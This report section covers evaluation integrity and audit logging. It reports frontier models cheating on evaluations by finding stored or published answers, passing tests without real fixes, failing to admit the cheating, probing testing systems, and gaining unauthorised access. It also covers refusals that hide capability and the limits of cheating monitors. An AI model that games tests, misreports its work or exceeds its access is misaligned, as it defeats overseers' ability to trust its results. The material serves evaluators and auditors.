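Agents can also spoil a run by cheating, for example by finding the stored answer instead of solving the task. METR reports many of its results as a 50% time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, this figure depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which it had detected cheating.

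| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The three methods would give different scores to a model that honestly solves 60 of 100 tasks, honestly fails 20 and cheats on 20. It would score 60% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if the evaluator discards those runs and 80% if cheating counts as success. Discarding them would be fair only if the model, without cheating, would have done about as well on those 20 tasks as on the other 80. Models may cheat more on tasks they find hard. METR also found that discarding the runs left it with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about an advanced model.

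METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It relied on additional evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, for its view that the model was not far ahead of others. Someone who saw only the 11.3-hour estimate would not have known how much it depended on the treatment of cheating.

METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had the right to review and approve the report before publication. It said the review had not changed the report's conclusions or tone. Readers cannot compare the drafts, so they have to rely on METR's statement, but they know that OpenAI could have asked for changes.

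An earlier METR report, from November 2025 on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, gives more detail about how people changed verdicts. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating. METR staff read the flagged runs, judged 14 to be real cheating, and changed them from successes to failures. This affected fewer than 4% of the runs but lowered the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

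The same monitor had caught 95% of known cheating by other models, but it might do less well on new kinds of cheating, and nobody reviewed all 358 unflagged runs by hand. METR published the result with and without the changed verdicts, so readers who disagree with its definition of cheating can see how much it affects the result.

METR also read many failed runs from an earlier version of the model and found seven tasks that seemed broken or unclear. Leaving them out raised the model's estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this procedure "highly biased" because it had examined only failures, and kept the lower figure as its main result. Leaving out the same tasks also raised GPT-5's estimate by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. METR later revised its task list more broadly and re-estimated the time horizons of 14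 models on the new version (METR, 2026).

### How government institutes treat spoiled runs

CAISI used language models to search its old evaluation logs for cheating, then had people check each case of successful cheating the models found. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks with code that satisfied the tests but did not properly fix the problem. OpenAI's o3 passed 2 by looking up later versions of the software. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, GPT-5 found published answers online in three runs and o3 did so in one.

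Such cases are easy to miss when reading only a few transcripts. Someone who read 50 of o4-mini's 498 runs at random would have had about a 59% chance of missing all five. CAISI therefore recommends screening the logs with several models that have been given the intended solutions, and having people check what the models flag. It warns that its own search could have missed cases.

CAISI suggests two ways to handle cheating. If it is rare, evaluators can find the affected runs and discard them. If it is common, a model can check every run and mark rule-breaking as failure. The two methods give different scores, as METR's results show, so an evaluator who switches between them should record the date of the change and recalculate older scores where possible.

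AISI checks transcripts by hand before publishing any capability test results. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it at least sometimes. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, none of its published results include successful cheating that went undetected. This is useful assurance about its process, but it can't rule out cheating that both people and software missed. Asking the models would not have ruled it out either, because they didn't reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

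One of AISI's tests was impossible to solve because someone had set it up incorrectly. The model's failure was useless as a measure of its ability, so there was good reason to exclude the run from a capability score. But the model had also tried to reach AISI's own testing systems through an outside service and triggered a security alert. If AISI had deleted the run as a technical fault, it would have lost evidence of risky behaviour.

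Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 attempts by nine models at cybersecurity tasks. Researchers first read a sample of failed attempts, then ran automated checks on the full set. One model refused to work in at least 30% of its attempts, often by submitting its refusal as an answer. The grader counted these attempts as failures, although they did not show whether the model could have solved the tasks.

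Suppose that model had solved 35% of all its attempts and refused 30%. Its success rate on the attempts it didn't refuse would be 50%. Dropping the refusals could still give a misleading figure if the model refused mostly the hardest tasks or mostly the most dangerous ones. A single score hides the choice of whether to count refusals, and reporting successes, genuine failures and refusals separately avoids this.

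AISI also did a quick check for the opposite problem and found no transcripts so short that the model must have guessed the answer immediately or the grader must have accepted something by mistake. The check covered successes as well as failures. According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI, AISI and other evaluators have since pooled their methods for reading transcripts in a joint paper, which includes advice on testing the software used to read them.

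### Results that change after publication

People can also change a result after publishing it. When OpenAI launched its Astra model in September 2026, the reporter Emily Forlini compared saved copies of the announcement and found changes to five figures. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, was 4.2% in the first copy, then 2%, and later 4.2% again. The published score for Anthropic's competing model, Fable 5.1, on a mathematics benchmark changed from 87.8% to 78% and finally to 83%.

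The Next Web judged that most of the changes favoured Astra, though two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark went up. An earlier OpenAI model, Sol, also rose from 5.5% to 11.5% on a cybersecurity benchmark. The higher figure came from a setting that customers could not buy, and OpenAI said it was looking into restoring the old figure. The saved copies show that the reported hallucination rate changed twice, but not whether this was because of a new test run, a different scoring method or a typing error.

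## Keeping a record that shows every change

A log, or audit trail, would have shown readers why the figures in OpenAI's Astra announcement changed. A team keeps one by adding an entry whenever someone changes a label, record, test item or verdict. How useful the log is depends on what each entry contains and who can alter it later.

### What each entry contains

| Field | What to store |
|---|---|
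| Item | A permanent number for the pair, test item or run, and the version of its text |
| Original value | The label, verdict or text before the change |
| New value | The label, verdict or text after the change |
| Role | Rater, reviewer, engineer or evaluator, with a code in place of a name |
| Time | Date and time from the server's clock |
| Reason code | A choice from a short list, with room for a comment |
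| Rule version | The version of the guidelines or exclusion rules in force |
| What the person could see | Any AI suggestion, earlier label, score or model name on the screen |
| Route | Why the person looked at this item, such as a random check or a complaint |

To change a label, a person adds a new entry to the log, and nobody overwrites or deletes the old ones. The latest entry gives the current label. A program builds the training file from the log. If the team records the last entry included in the file, anyone with access can rebuild the exact file used to train a particular model.

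The list of reasons for changes should separate factual errors from differences of opinion, because a later reader may want to undo only the changes based on opinion. The recorded version of the rules should also cover informal instructions, such as a team lead's message about long answers.

People comparing two answers always see the answers, so for preference labels the "could see" field records whether they could also see suggested labels, reward-model scores, colleagues' labels or the names of the models. For a verdict on a test run, the field mainly records whether the person could see the tested model's name and the automated grader's decision.

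Reviewers should also log checks that change nothing. Without those entries, a log of 50 changes could come from 60 checks or from 6,000. Fifty changes in 60 checks would mean that the labels are very poor or that the reviewer overrules almost everyone, while 50 in 6,000 would mean that fewer than 1% of the checked labels needed changing.

### A preference label, entry by entry

The medicine example from the start of the report would produce a log like this, with a later check and a privacy edit added:

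| Entry | Time | Person | Old value | New value | Reason | Could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 May, 09:14 | Rater 12 | None | A much better | First label | Answers only |
| 2 | 4 May, 09:16 | Rater 12 | A much better | A slightly better | Reread the answers | Own label |
| 3 | 5 May, 14:02 | Reviewer 3 | A slightly better | B much better | Wrong dose in A | Rater's label |
| 4 | 7 May, 10:30 | Reviewer 8 | B much better | B much better | Random check | Answers only |
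| 5 | 12 May, 16:45 | Engineer 2 | Text version 1 | Text version 2 | Removed a name from the prompt | Final label |

The first four entries fall under version 2.1 of the rating guidelines and the fifth under version 4 of the privacy policy.

A reader can see from the log that the rater had doubts within two minutes and that the reviewer had a factual reason for the switch. The reader can also count how often Reviewer 3 gives that reason and check whether the changes favour one type of answer.

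Entry 4 is good evidence that the switch was right, because Reviewer 8 chose B without seeing anyone else's label. If Reviewer 8 had chosen A, the team would have had a dispute to settle, and both judgments would have stayed in the log.

All four judgments refer to the first version of the text. Removing a name probably doesn't affect which answer is better, but nobody has judged the edited version, so a cautious reader can leave such pairs out. The dates also matter, because a model trained on the evening of 4 May was trained on a label that rated A slightly better, while one trained two days later was trained on a label that rated B much better.

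### A safety-test run, entry by entry

Suppose evaluators ask an agent to tidy a company's files and want to know whether it deletes backups without permission. Run 231 goes like this:

| Entry | Time | Person or program | Old value | New value | Reason | Could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 June, 11:00 | Test program | None | Started, output filter off | Planned run | Not applicable |
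| 2 | 2 June, 11:20 | Evaluator 4 | Agent working alone | Evaluator logs in for the agent | Login page timed out | Transcript, model's name |
| 3 | 2 June, 11:52 | Automated grader | No verdict | Safe | Main folder intact | Files in main folder |
| 4 | 3 June, 15:10 | Reviewer 5 | Safe | Unsafe | Agent deleted a backup elsewhere | Transcript, grader's verdict |
| 5 | 4 June, 09:30 | Engineer 7 | Counted | Excluded | Login fault | Model's name, verdict |
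| 6 | 4 June, 10:05 | Test program | None | Run 231b started | Repeat of run 231 | Not applicable |
| 7 | 4 June, 10:58 | Automated grader | No verdict | Safe | Main folder intact | Files in main folder |

The published table of results would show one safe run, but the log records an unsafe run that an engineer excluded while knowing both the verdict and the model's name.

The engineer may have been right to exclude this run. The login page did time out, and Evaluator 4 recorded this before anyone knew the verdict. But the agent deleted the backup after the evaluator had dealt with the fault, so the fault may be unrelated to the deletion. A reader can search for every run with the same fault to find out whether the engineer also excluded the ones with safe verdicts.

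The repeat is also weaker evidence than it looks, because only the automated grader checked it, and that grader had missed the deletion in the original run. As with AISI's faulty test, the risky behaviour belongs in the report even if run 231 does not count towards the failure rate.

### What the log costs

In the earlier example with 10,000 pairs, a contractor's reviewer overwrote 1,200 labels. If choosing a reason takes 15 seconds per label, logging those changes would have taken five hours. The software can fill in most of the other fields. Rechecking a random 5% of the 8,800 pairs that the reviewer left alone would take longer, about 22 hours at three minutes each.

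Storage costs little by comparison. The 20,000 first labels (two per pair), 1,200 changes and 440 checks make 21,640 entries, or about 22 megabytes at a kilobyte each. Transcripts of agents' work take more space, but the case for keeping them is similar. In *Graceful Forgetting II. Data as a Process*, de Cheveigné (2022) argues that nobody can recover discarded data or know in advance what later users will need, so curators should put off discarding anything until they run out of room. The argument excludes computing costs, and privacy can be another good reason to delete data.

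Making the judgments costs much more than storing them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that coding and settling 72 annotation tasks by hand took about €6,300 of staff time, or roughly €88 per task. They also kept the coders' answers from before the discussions, which took up negligible storage and let them compare their language model with individual coders.

### How a chain of hashes exposes later edits

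Someone may still try to rewrite the log. Buta's *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail* describes a common weakness in drug companies' record systems. The application can only add rows to the log, but a database administrator can edit or delete those rows directly, and nobody would be able to tell.

Chaining the entries together with hashes makes this much harder. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length that serves as its fingerprint. With SHA-256, a widely used one, changing a single character produces an entirely different fingerprint, and there is no known practical way to find two texts with the same one. Each entry in the chain stores a hash of its own contents together with the hash of the entry before it:

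hash of entry n = H(contents of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

In a toy version, each entry is a number, and H multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the entry, and keeps the remainder after division by 97. Starting from 0, the entries 12, 45 and 30 give the hashes 12, 68 and 31. If someone later changes 45 to 44, the second hash should be 67, not the stored 68. If they also replace 68 with 67, the third hash should be 21, not the stored 31. To hide the edit, they have to recalculate the second hash and every hash after it.

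With the toy function, they could instead change the third entry from 30 to 40, which would bring the last hash back to 31. With SHA-256, finding a change that restores the last hash is infeasible in practice.

The chain alone does not stop someone who controls the whole database from changing a row undetected, because they can recalculate all the later hashes. Buta writes that a team with a chain can "mathematically prove" that nobody has modified the rows, but this is true only if someone outside the team's control holds a copy of a recent hash. If an outsider has stored 31, they can detect a rewritten log that ends in 21. They can also detect that the last few entries were deleted, which the chain alone would not show because the shorter chain has no visible break.

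Buta treats this as an extra step for high-risk uses and suggests signing the latest hash every day with an offline key or sending it to an independent time-stamping service. An AI team should probably do it from the start, because the people with a reason to improve a score may also run the database. Even then, someone could rewrite the current day's entries before the team sends that day's hash.

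Buta also warns about some practical mistakes. If two servers add entries at once, both may build on the same earlier hash and split the chain, so the database has to accept one entry at a time. The software must format an entry in exactly the same way every time it hashes it, or a harmless difference in spacing will look like tampering. If a team has records from before the chain began, it should state when the chain began. Adding hashes to the older records can't prove they are unaltered, because whoever adds the hashes could have changed the records first.

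### What the chain cannot show

A chain protects entries only after someone has made them. If a rater settles on an answer in a private note, or a manager edits a spreadsheet before uploading it, the log starts with the edited value. A team can catch some changes made outside the log by rebuilding the training file from the log and comparing it with the file engineers used. Any label that differs has changed without an entry.

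The chain also can't show whether a recorded reason is true. A reviewer who dislikes cautious answers might select "factual error" every time, and every hash would be correct. To test for this, the team can give a sample of those changes to another reviewer and ask them to identify the error without seeing the first reviewer's comment. The "could see" field has a similar limit, because the software can record what it displayed but not what a colleague told the reviewer in person.

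### Protecting raters and test questions

A record of every hesitation could lead to the surveillance that Muller and Strohmayer warned against. A contractor might use the timestamps to measure how fast each person works, or penalise raters who change their minds. If the record stores codes instead of names, an auditor can see that one reviewer made most of the changes without learning who it was. In a small team, though, a role and an exact time may still identify someone. The published version could give only the date, and a separate group could hold the list that links codes to names.

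The team can reduce the risk further by agreeing in writing not to use the log to set pay or discipline people. Raters who know about this agreement also have less reason to hide when they change their minds. Kunilovskaya and colleagues give a related warning that reporting standards should not push researchers to collect unnecessary sensitive details about raters.

The log keeps everything, but privacy rules may require the team to delete personal data in prompts. The team can store the text separately and put only its hash in the log, so that the chain can still be verified after the text is deleted. The team should add a long random string to each text before hashing it, and delete the string along with the text. Otherwise, anyone could guess the deleted text and check the guess against the hash, for example by hashing "safe" and "unsafe" to see which one matches.

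The same method lets a team publish its log without revealing test questions, which developers might otherwise include in a model's training data. Readers can then see how many answers changed and when, but not whether the changes were right. To judge that, someone outside the team still has to read the questions under a confidentiality agreement.

### Rules to set before the results come in

A process can be biased even if every change is logged, so the team also needs rules about what people may change and which items they check.

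Teams should write exclusion rules before anyone sees the results. A usable rule might exclude any run in which the test server returned an error before the agent's first action, regardless of the verdict. A rule like "Exclude broken runs" is too vague, because someone who already knows the score would have to decide which runs count as broken.

Choosing a rule after seeing the scores tends to raise the reported score, even when people are honest. Suppose four cut-offs for removing doubtful labels are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the scores are independent, reporting the best of the four adds about 1.03 points on average. For the four cut-offs that Yeh and Li tried, the gain would probably be smaller relative to the noise, since scores from similar cut-offs tend to move together.

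To prove that the rule predates testing, the team can add it to the hash chain and send the entry's hash to an outsider before testing starts. If an unforeseen problem comes up, the team can add a new version of the rule, mark it as unplanned, and report the score under both versions.

Each rater's label needs its own entry, even when the training file uses a majority vote. A later team can then give narrow majorities less weight or train on the share of raters who chose each answer.

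A reviewer should also check a random sample of unchanged items, for the same reason that evaluators need to sample answers where a model and the answer key agree. To address suspicion that it picked convenient items, the team can choose a random number that determines the selection, send its hash to an outsider before rating begins, and reveal the number afterwards. Raters then cannot know which items a reviewer will check, and the team cannot change the selection later.

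Finally, the report should give results with and without the corrections. Say a model passes 350 of 500 runs. Reviewers change 14 fails to passes and 3 passes to fails, then exclude 9 runs (7 fails and 2 passes).

| Stage | Passes | Runs counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First verdicts | 350 | 500 | 70.0% |
| After changed verdicts | 361 | 500 | 72.2% |
| After exclusions | 359 | 491 | 73.1% |

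These three lines show that people's decisions added 3.1 points, about a third of that through exclusions. The counts in each direction also matter, because a split of 14 changes one way and 3 the other is a reason to ask how reviewers chose which runs to check.

### What existing standards would capture

A datasheet accompanies a dataset and describes, for the dataset as a whole, where the data came from and how people labelled and cleaned them. A good one might state that reviewers settled disagreements and how many labels they changed, but it would not show the original label of pair 417.

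PROV is the World Wide Web Consortium's general model for recording where data came from. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its three basic elements. An entity is a thing with fixed properties, such as one version of a label. An activity uses or produces entities, and an agent bears some responsibility for what happened. When a reviewer changes a label, PROV treats the new label as a separate entity and a revision of the old one, which suits a log that never overwrites anything.

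PROV can also record an exclusion as an "invalidation" and use a "plan" to identify the version of the guidelines a reviewer followed. "Usage" marks when an activity began to use an entity, and PROV assumes that the entity could not have affected the activity before then. A team could record that a reviewer opened an AI suggestion at 14:05, three minutes after choosing a label.

PROV has no standard field for the reason behind a revision, and most of its fields are optional. If a record does not mention an AI suggestion, the reviewer may not have seen one, or the team may not have recorded it. A team that adopts PROV should add its own reason field and require an explicit "no" when a reviewer saw no suggestion.

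The US rule 21 CFR Part 11 covers electronic records that companies must keep for the FDA. Its section on audit trails, in eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, requires computer-generated, time-stamped entries whenever an operator creates, modifies or deletes a record. Changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information", and companies must keep the trail for at least as long as the record. The rule comes closest to the log described here, although it was not written for preference data. It does not require a reason for each change or a note of what the person could see, and Buta confirms that it does not require hash chains.

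Reporting standards for evaluations mostly concern the method. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers report, for every task, how many raters the team used, how it recruited and trained them, and how it controlled quality. For labels from AI models, they similarly want papers to report the exact model version, the prompts, the decision rules and the sampling settings. These details would help a reader repeat an evaluation, but a paper could report all of them without showing which verdicts changed.

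| Standard | Keeps the old value | Time | Reason | What the person could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | No | No | In general terms | No |
| PROV | Yes, if recorded | Optional | Only if the team adds a field | Optional |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kunilovskaya and colleagues' recommendations | No | No | In general terms | No |

A European standard on dataset quality may eventually go further. Its summary in StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence* covers data collection and preparation, and ways to measure whether data are complete and correct. VDE, a German electrical engineering and IT association, expects the standard to be a first choice for companies that want to comply with the EU's AI Act, and lists "versioning and traceability" among the things they should document. That phrase could mean a history of every label or just a version number for each file.

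### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act requires some providers to document how they prepare data. It has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

The European Commission's copy of *Article 10* requires data governance practices for high-risk systems that cover annotation, labelling and cleaning. It also requires datasets to be free of errors "to the best extent possible". This gives providers a reason to correct labels, but the article does not require them to keep the old ones.

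Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires written procedures for labelling, filtering and "any other operation regarding the data" before a system goes on sale. That wording is broad enough to include corrections. But a provider could meet the requirement with a written procedure that tells reviewers to type over wrong labels without recording the originals.

The European Commission's copy of *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation to describe, where relevant, labelling procedures and cleaning methods. The documentation must also include test logs and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. A signed log makes someone answerable for the result, which could discourage careless changes. The annex does not require the log to include the first verdict as well as the final one.

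Article 12 ("Record-keeping"), also on the European Commission's site, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records cover how the system operates, not how people prepared its training data. The article's most detailed clause covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, and requires the logs to identify who verified a result. Of these provisions, this clause comes closest to requiring a record of one person's check of one output, but it applies only once the system is in use.

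The European Union postponed the start dates in July 2026. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready for the original date of 2 August 2026.

| Duties | Apply to | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 10, 12 and 17, and Annex IV | High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 10, 12 and 17, and Annex IV | AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
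| Annex XI | General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the same two dates for logging. Systems already on the market before the relevant date can stay there without meeting the new duties, as long as their design does not change significantly. A provider could therefore sell an older system for years without documenting how people labelled its data.

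Most preference labels for chatbots fall under the rules for general-purpose models. These rules already apply, but developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission (2025). Prighter's *Annex XI* lists documentation that includes the number of data points and the methods of "cleaning, filtering, etc." Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also describe their evaluation methods and results and, where applicable, their red-teaming and fine-tuning.

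None of these articles or annexes explicitly requires a record of each changed label. A provider can meet the documentation duties by describing its process accurately, even if nobody can trace what happened to a particular item. The log would still be useful for compliance. The European Commission's *Recital 71*, which explains the purpose of the records, says they should contain what is needed to assess whether a system meets the requirements. If an authority doubts that a provider followed its own labelling procedure, individual entries are much better evidence than the written procedure.

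### Whether people will keep correcting errors

Logging could make the data worse if reviewers leave mistakes uncorrected to avoid filling in a form or drawing attention to themselves. There is little evidence on how often this happens. The closest evidence on documentation rules comes from research papers, where the 2022 checklist had no clear immediate effect on reporting.

A checklist relies on authors to describe their work after they finish it, whereas software can require a reason before saving a change. Logging should therefore affect what people record more than a checklist does, but it may not improve the quality of the reasons. If nearly all changes have the first reason code on the list, reviewers are probably selecting it without considering the others.

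Credit for good corrections might offset some of the reluctance. A Research Data Alliance working group recommends using PROV to link people to their work on research collections, partly because a lack of professional reward leaves many collections poorly maintained. Raters could choose whether to be named, since some would value the recognition and others would prefer to stay anonymous.

A team can test whether asking for reasons makes its own reviewers fix fewer errors. It could plant known errors in the data, ask a random half of the reviewers to give a reason for each change, and compare how many planted errors each half fixes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share fixed from 80% to 70%, it would need about 290 planted errors in each group, and more if reviewers differ widely in skill. If the group giving reasons fixes noticeably fewer errors, the team could keep the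 automatic fields for every change and ask for a reason only on a random sample.

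## Checking a pipeline whose changes were not recorded

Outside auditors and teams that inherit old data often have no log of changes. They can still find traces of past changes in the number of items at each step, old copies of the files, the labels, and the habits of individual raters. Counting items is a sensible first check because it takes the least effort.

### Reconciling the counts at each step

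The number of items that enter a step should equal the number that leave it plus the number removed there. An auditor can collect these figures from sources that different people control, such as the contractor's invoice, the folder of transcripts and the table behind the published score.

Say evaluators planned 750 runs for each of two models, and the auditor finds these counts:

| Stage | Model A | Model B |
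|---|---|---|
| Planned runs | 750 | 750 |
| Saved transcripts | 776 | 754 |
| Runs in the average | 750 | 750 |

The averages cover the planned number of runs, so checking only the final total would reveal nothing wrong. But the evaluators ran model A an extra 26 times and left 26 of its runs out. The auditor should read the omitted runs next. If 24 of them failed, while A fails only a third of its other runs, the evaluators may have repeated runs because A failed them, or because the runs really were broken. Checking the counted runs for the same faults would help to tell which.

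Counts can also expose a mistake in a summary. METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic used a survey about its model as evidence that the risk from automated research was low. In the survey summary, one missing response was counted as negative. Separate totals for positive, negative and missing responses, each compared with the raw data, would catch this. METR also thought the sample was too small to be much evidence about the overall risk, and a single response matters more in a small survey.

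The starting total is sometimes incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude models might have reached the internet. The search found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems but missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic noticed while assembling transcripts to share with METR. That set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. An auditor can guard against such gaps by building the list of runs from an independent source, such as billing records.

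### Comparing stored versions

Counting rows can't detect an overwritten label, because the row is still there. To find one, the auditor needs an older copy of the file. The first place to look is in backups, but contractors and research partners may also have copies, and a web archive may have a copy of a public dataset. Copies made for training runs are especially useful, because they show what data a model was trained on.

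The auditor should match items by a permanent number, or by their exact text if they have no numbers. Otherwise, a file that someone has only re-sorted will seem to contain thousands of changes. The comparison should separate changed labels, changed text, removed items and added items. If the text changed but the label stayed the same, perhaps nobody judged the new text.

Comparing two copies of the labels shows only the net change between them. If one reviewer switched a label from A to B on Monday and another switched it back on Thursday, the copies from Sunday and Friday will both have A.

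### Relabelling a random sample blind

New raters can label a random sample without seeing the stored labels or knowing which model wrote each answer. People often disagree even with their own earlier choices, so the direction of the disagreements is more informative than their number. For example, the new raters might reverse 60 of 500 labels. If 30 reversals switch to the longer answer and 30 to the shorter one, ordinary noise could explain them. If 50 switch to the longer answer, the stored labels favour short answers more than the new raters do. A reviewer's edits could have caused this, but so could a difference in taste between the original and new raters.

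A blind sample can also reveal that someone rechecked only a model's failures. In the 100-item example at the start, the answer key was wrong on 5 of the 20 failures and 4 of the 80 passes. After the recheck, it was wrong on none of the 15 remaining failures and still wrong on 4 of the 85 passes. In an uncorrected key, errors tend to be more common among the failures, as they were for ImageNet. Finding errors only among the passes therefore suggests a selective review, although a sample of several hundred items is needed to see this clearly.

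An auditor needs a random sample to estimate how many labels are wrong. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks* (Peters, Hashemi and Rae, 2023) describes a different kind of audit, on ratings of search results for music, video and apps. Experts could overturn the raters' labels, and the team trained a program on the experts' decisions to predict which labels were wrong, using clues such as the rater's past errors and the time spent on the task. Checking the labels most likely to be wrong first made audits of the music ratings about 40% more efficient.

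Targeted checking works well for fixing errors, but it gives a misleading estimate of how many there are. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong. A random check of 500 would find about 50 errors, while a targeted check of 500 might find 100. An auditor who treated the targeted sample as random would estimate that 2,000 labels were wrong. The program also learns what these experts regard as an error, so it could miss mistakes that the experts and raters share.

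### Raters who are too uniform

Unusually consistent labels can be a sign that someone other than the named rater produced or changed them. If people typically repeat only about two thirds of their own choices on close comparisons, two raters who agree on 95% of such comparisons probably didn't judge them independently. They may have discussed the items, followed a model's suggestions or had a reviewer overwrite their disagreements. The file could also contain only pairs that passed a filter for agreement.

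Shvets proposes a more specific check for text that raters divide into segments and label. The expert placed boundaries more consistently than labels in all three Sumerian myths, by 0.30 to 0.45 in kappa. For three AI models that each did the same task ten times, the same difference ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. If supposedly human work has labels as consistent as its boundaries, it would therefore look more like a model's.

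The expert also tended to use nearly the same sequence of labels each time but start a label one step earlier or later, while the models usually started it in the same place. Shvets noticed this pattern before designing the test for it, so the pattern needs to be confirmed on new data.

The study had only one human reader, so it doesn't show how many honest raters would fail the check. One model's difference on one myth was almost as large as the human's, so some AI-written labels would pass. The result could justify talking to a rater or looking at the platform's logs, but not dismissing the rater, because a careful person who keeps notes might be very consistent too.

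### Do the changes favour one model?

Once the auditor has a list of differences between two versions, a simple test shows whether they lean in one direction. Suppose 20 verdicts changed and 16 of the changes favour model A, either by turning one of its fails into a pass or by turning a rival's pass into a fail. If each change were equally likely to help A or the rival, the chance of a split at least that uneven in either direction would be:

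2 × (4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.012

The numbers in brackets are how many ways exactly 16, 17, 18, 19 or 20 of the 20 changes can favour A. A split this uneven would happen by chance about 1.2% of the time.

Chance is then an unlikely explanation, but bad faith is not the only alternative. If reviewers read only A's failures, they could only turn fails into passes, so every change would favour A. All 20 changes would go the same way even if each correction was right and the reviewers had no preference between the models. By chance, that would happen about once in 500,000 tries. A split of 16 to 4 could easily arise if reviewers read many of A's failures and a few of its rival's.

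A stronger model can also gain more from honest corrections to an answer key, because it is more likely to have answered correctly where the key was wrong. The auditor should therefore find out which items the reviewers opened and why, and have someone recheck the changed verdicts blind.

The test assumes that the changes are independent. If 12 of the 16 changes in A's favour came from one repair to a grading program, they count as a single decision. That leaves nine decisions, five for A and four against, which is the most even split possible. A small number of decisions also gives weak evidence, since even a split of 5 to 0 would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

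### How far unrecorded changes could move a score

If no old version survives, the auditor can still calculate how much a given number of changes could have moved a score. When the score is the share of *n* items that a model passed, changing *k* verdicts moves it by at most *k/n*. With 500 items, eight changes can move the score by 1.6 percentage points, enough to reverse a 1.5-point lead.

This is the worst case, in which all 10 changes move the score in the same direction. If 7 raise it and 3 lower it, the net change is only 0.8 points.

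The same limit applies to exclusions if *n* is the number of items before anyone removed any. Dropping 10 failures from a model that passed 350 of 500 items raises its score by 1.4 points, to 71.4%. Two situations need a wider limit:

- **Changes to the answer key.** One edit can take a pass from one model and give a pass to another. Ten edited answers among 500 can therefore move the gap between two models by 4 points.
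- **Averages of categories.** RewardBench averages four category scores. If one category had 400 items, 10 changes there could move the total by about 0.6 points, roughly twice what dividing 10 by all 2,985 items would suggest.

The bound also helps the auditor decide how many items to recheck. If eight wrong verdicts among 500 could have produced the lead, a random sample of 100 would miss all eight about 17% of the time. The auditor would need to sample about 156 items for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Rechecking would reveal only changes that left a wrong verdict, but correct changes can also bias the score if they were made selectively.

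Training data has no equally simple limit. Shi and colleagues deliberately flipped labels and showed that a few well-chosen changes can affect a reward model's safety score far out of proportion to their number.

### Rerunning the analysis under every defensible rule

When nobody knows which cleaning rules a team tried, an auditor can calculate the result under all the reasonable ones. For example, evaluators might choose among three ways to treat crashed runs, two ways to count cheating, two versions of the answer key and two task lists. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. The auditor should list them before seeing any results, drop any whose choices contradict each other, and score every model under each of the rest.

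If model A leads in all 24 cases, the choice of rules hardly matters, but if it leads in only 9, reporting a single score hides serious uncertainty. Grouping the results by each choice in turn also helps, since one choice, such as how to count cheating, may account for most of the variation.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, July 2026) shows why reviewing one finished analysis is not enough. In the study, AI agents analysed real data on four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and whether coffee is good for health. The researchers gave each agent a short prompt stating one of two opposing beliefs, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and reported one.

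The agents' reported results followed their assigned beliefs. Agents with a pro-immigration prompt tended to find that immigration raised support for welfare, and those with an anti-immigration prompt tended to find the opposite. This gap was 72% as large as the one among human researchers who had analysed the same data. Scrambling the data to remove any real relationship between immigration and support for welfare reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

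Most of these analyses looked sound. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field checked 40 of them, with three reviewers per report, and a majority passed 31. The reviewers saw a summary like one in a published paper, without the other 99 models the agent had tried. Agreement among them was fairly weak, so passing the review does not guarantee quality. But opposing beliefs did not significantly change the AI reviewer's pass rate, which suggests that bad analysis was not the main source of the gap.

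The logs show that the results of agents with opposing prompts were nearly the same in the first of ten rounds, then diverged as the agents chose what to try next. Two agents found almost identical negative effects of immigration. The agent with the anti-immigration prompt treated this as a finding, while the other treated it as a flaw to correct with further adjustments. People who recheck only unwelcome verdicts create much the same bias.

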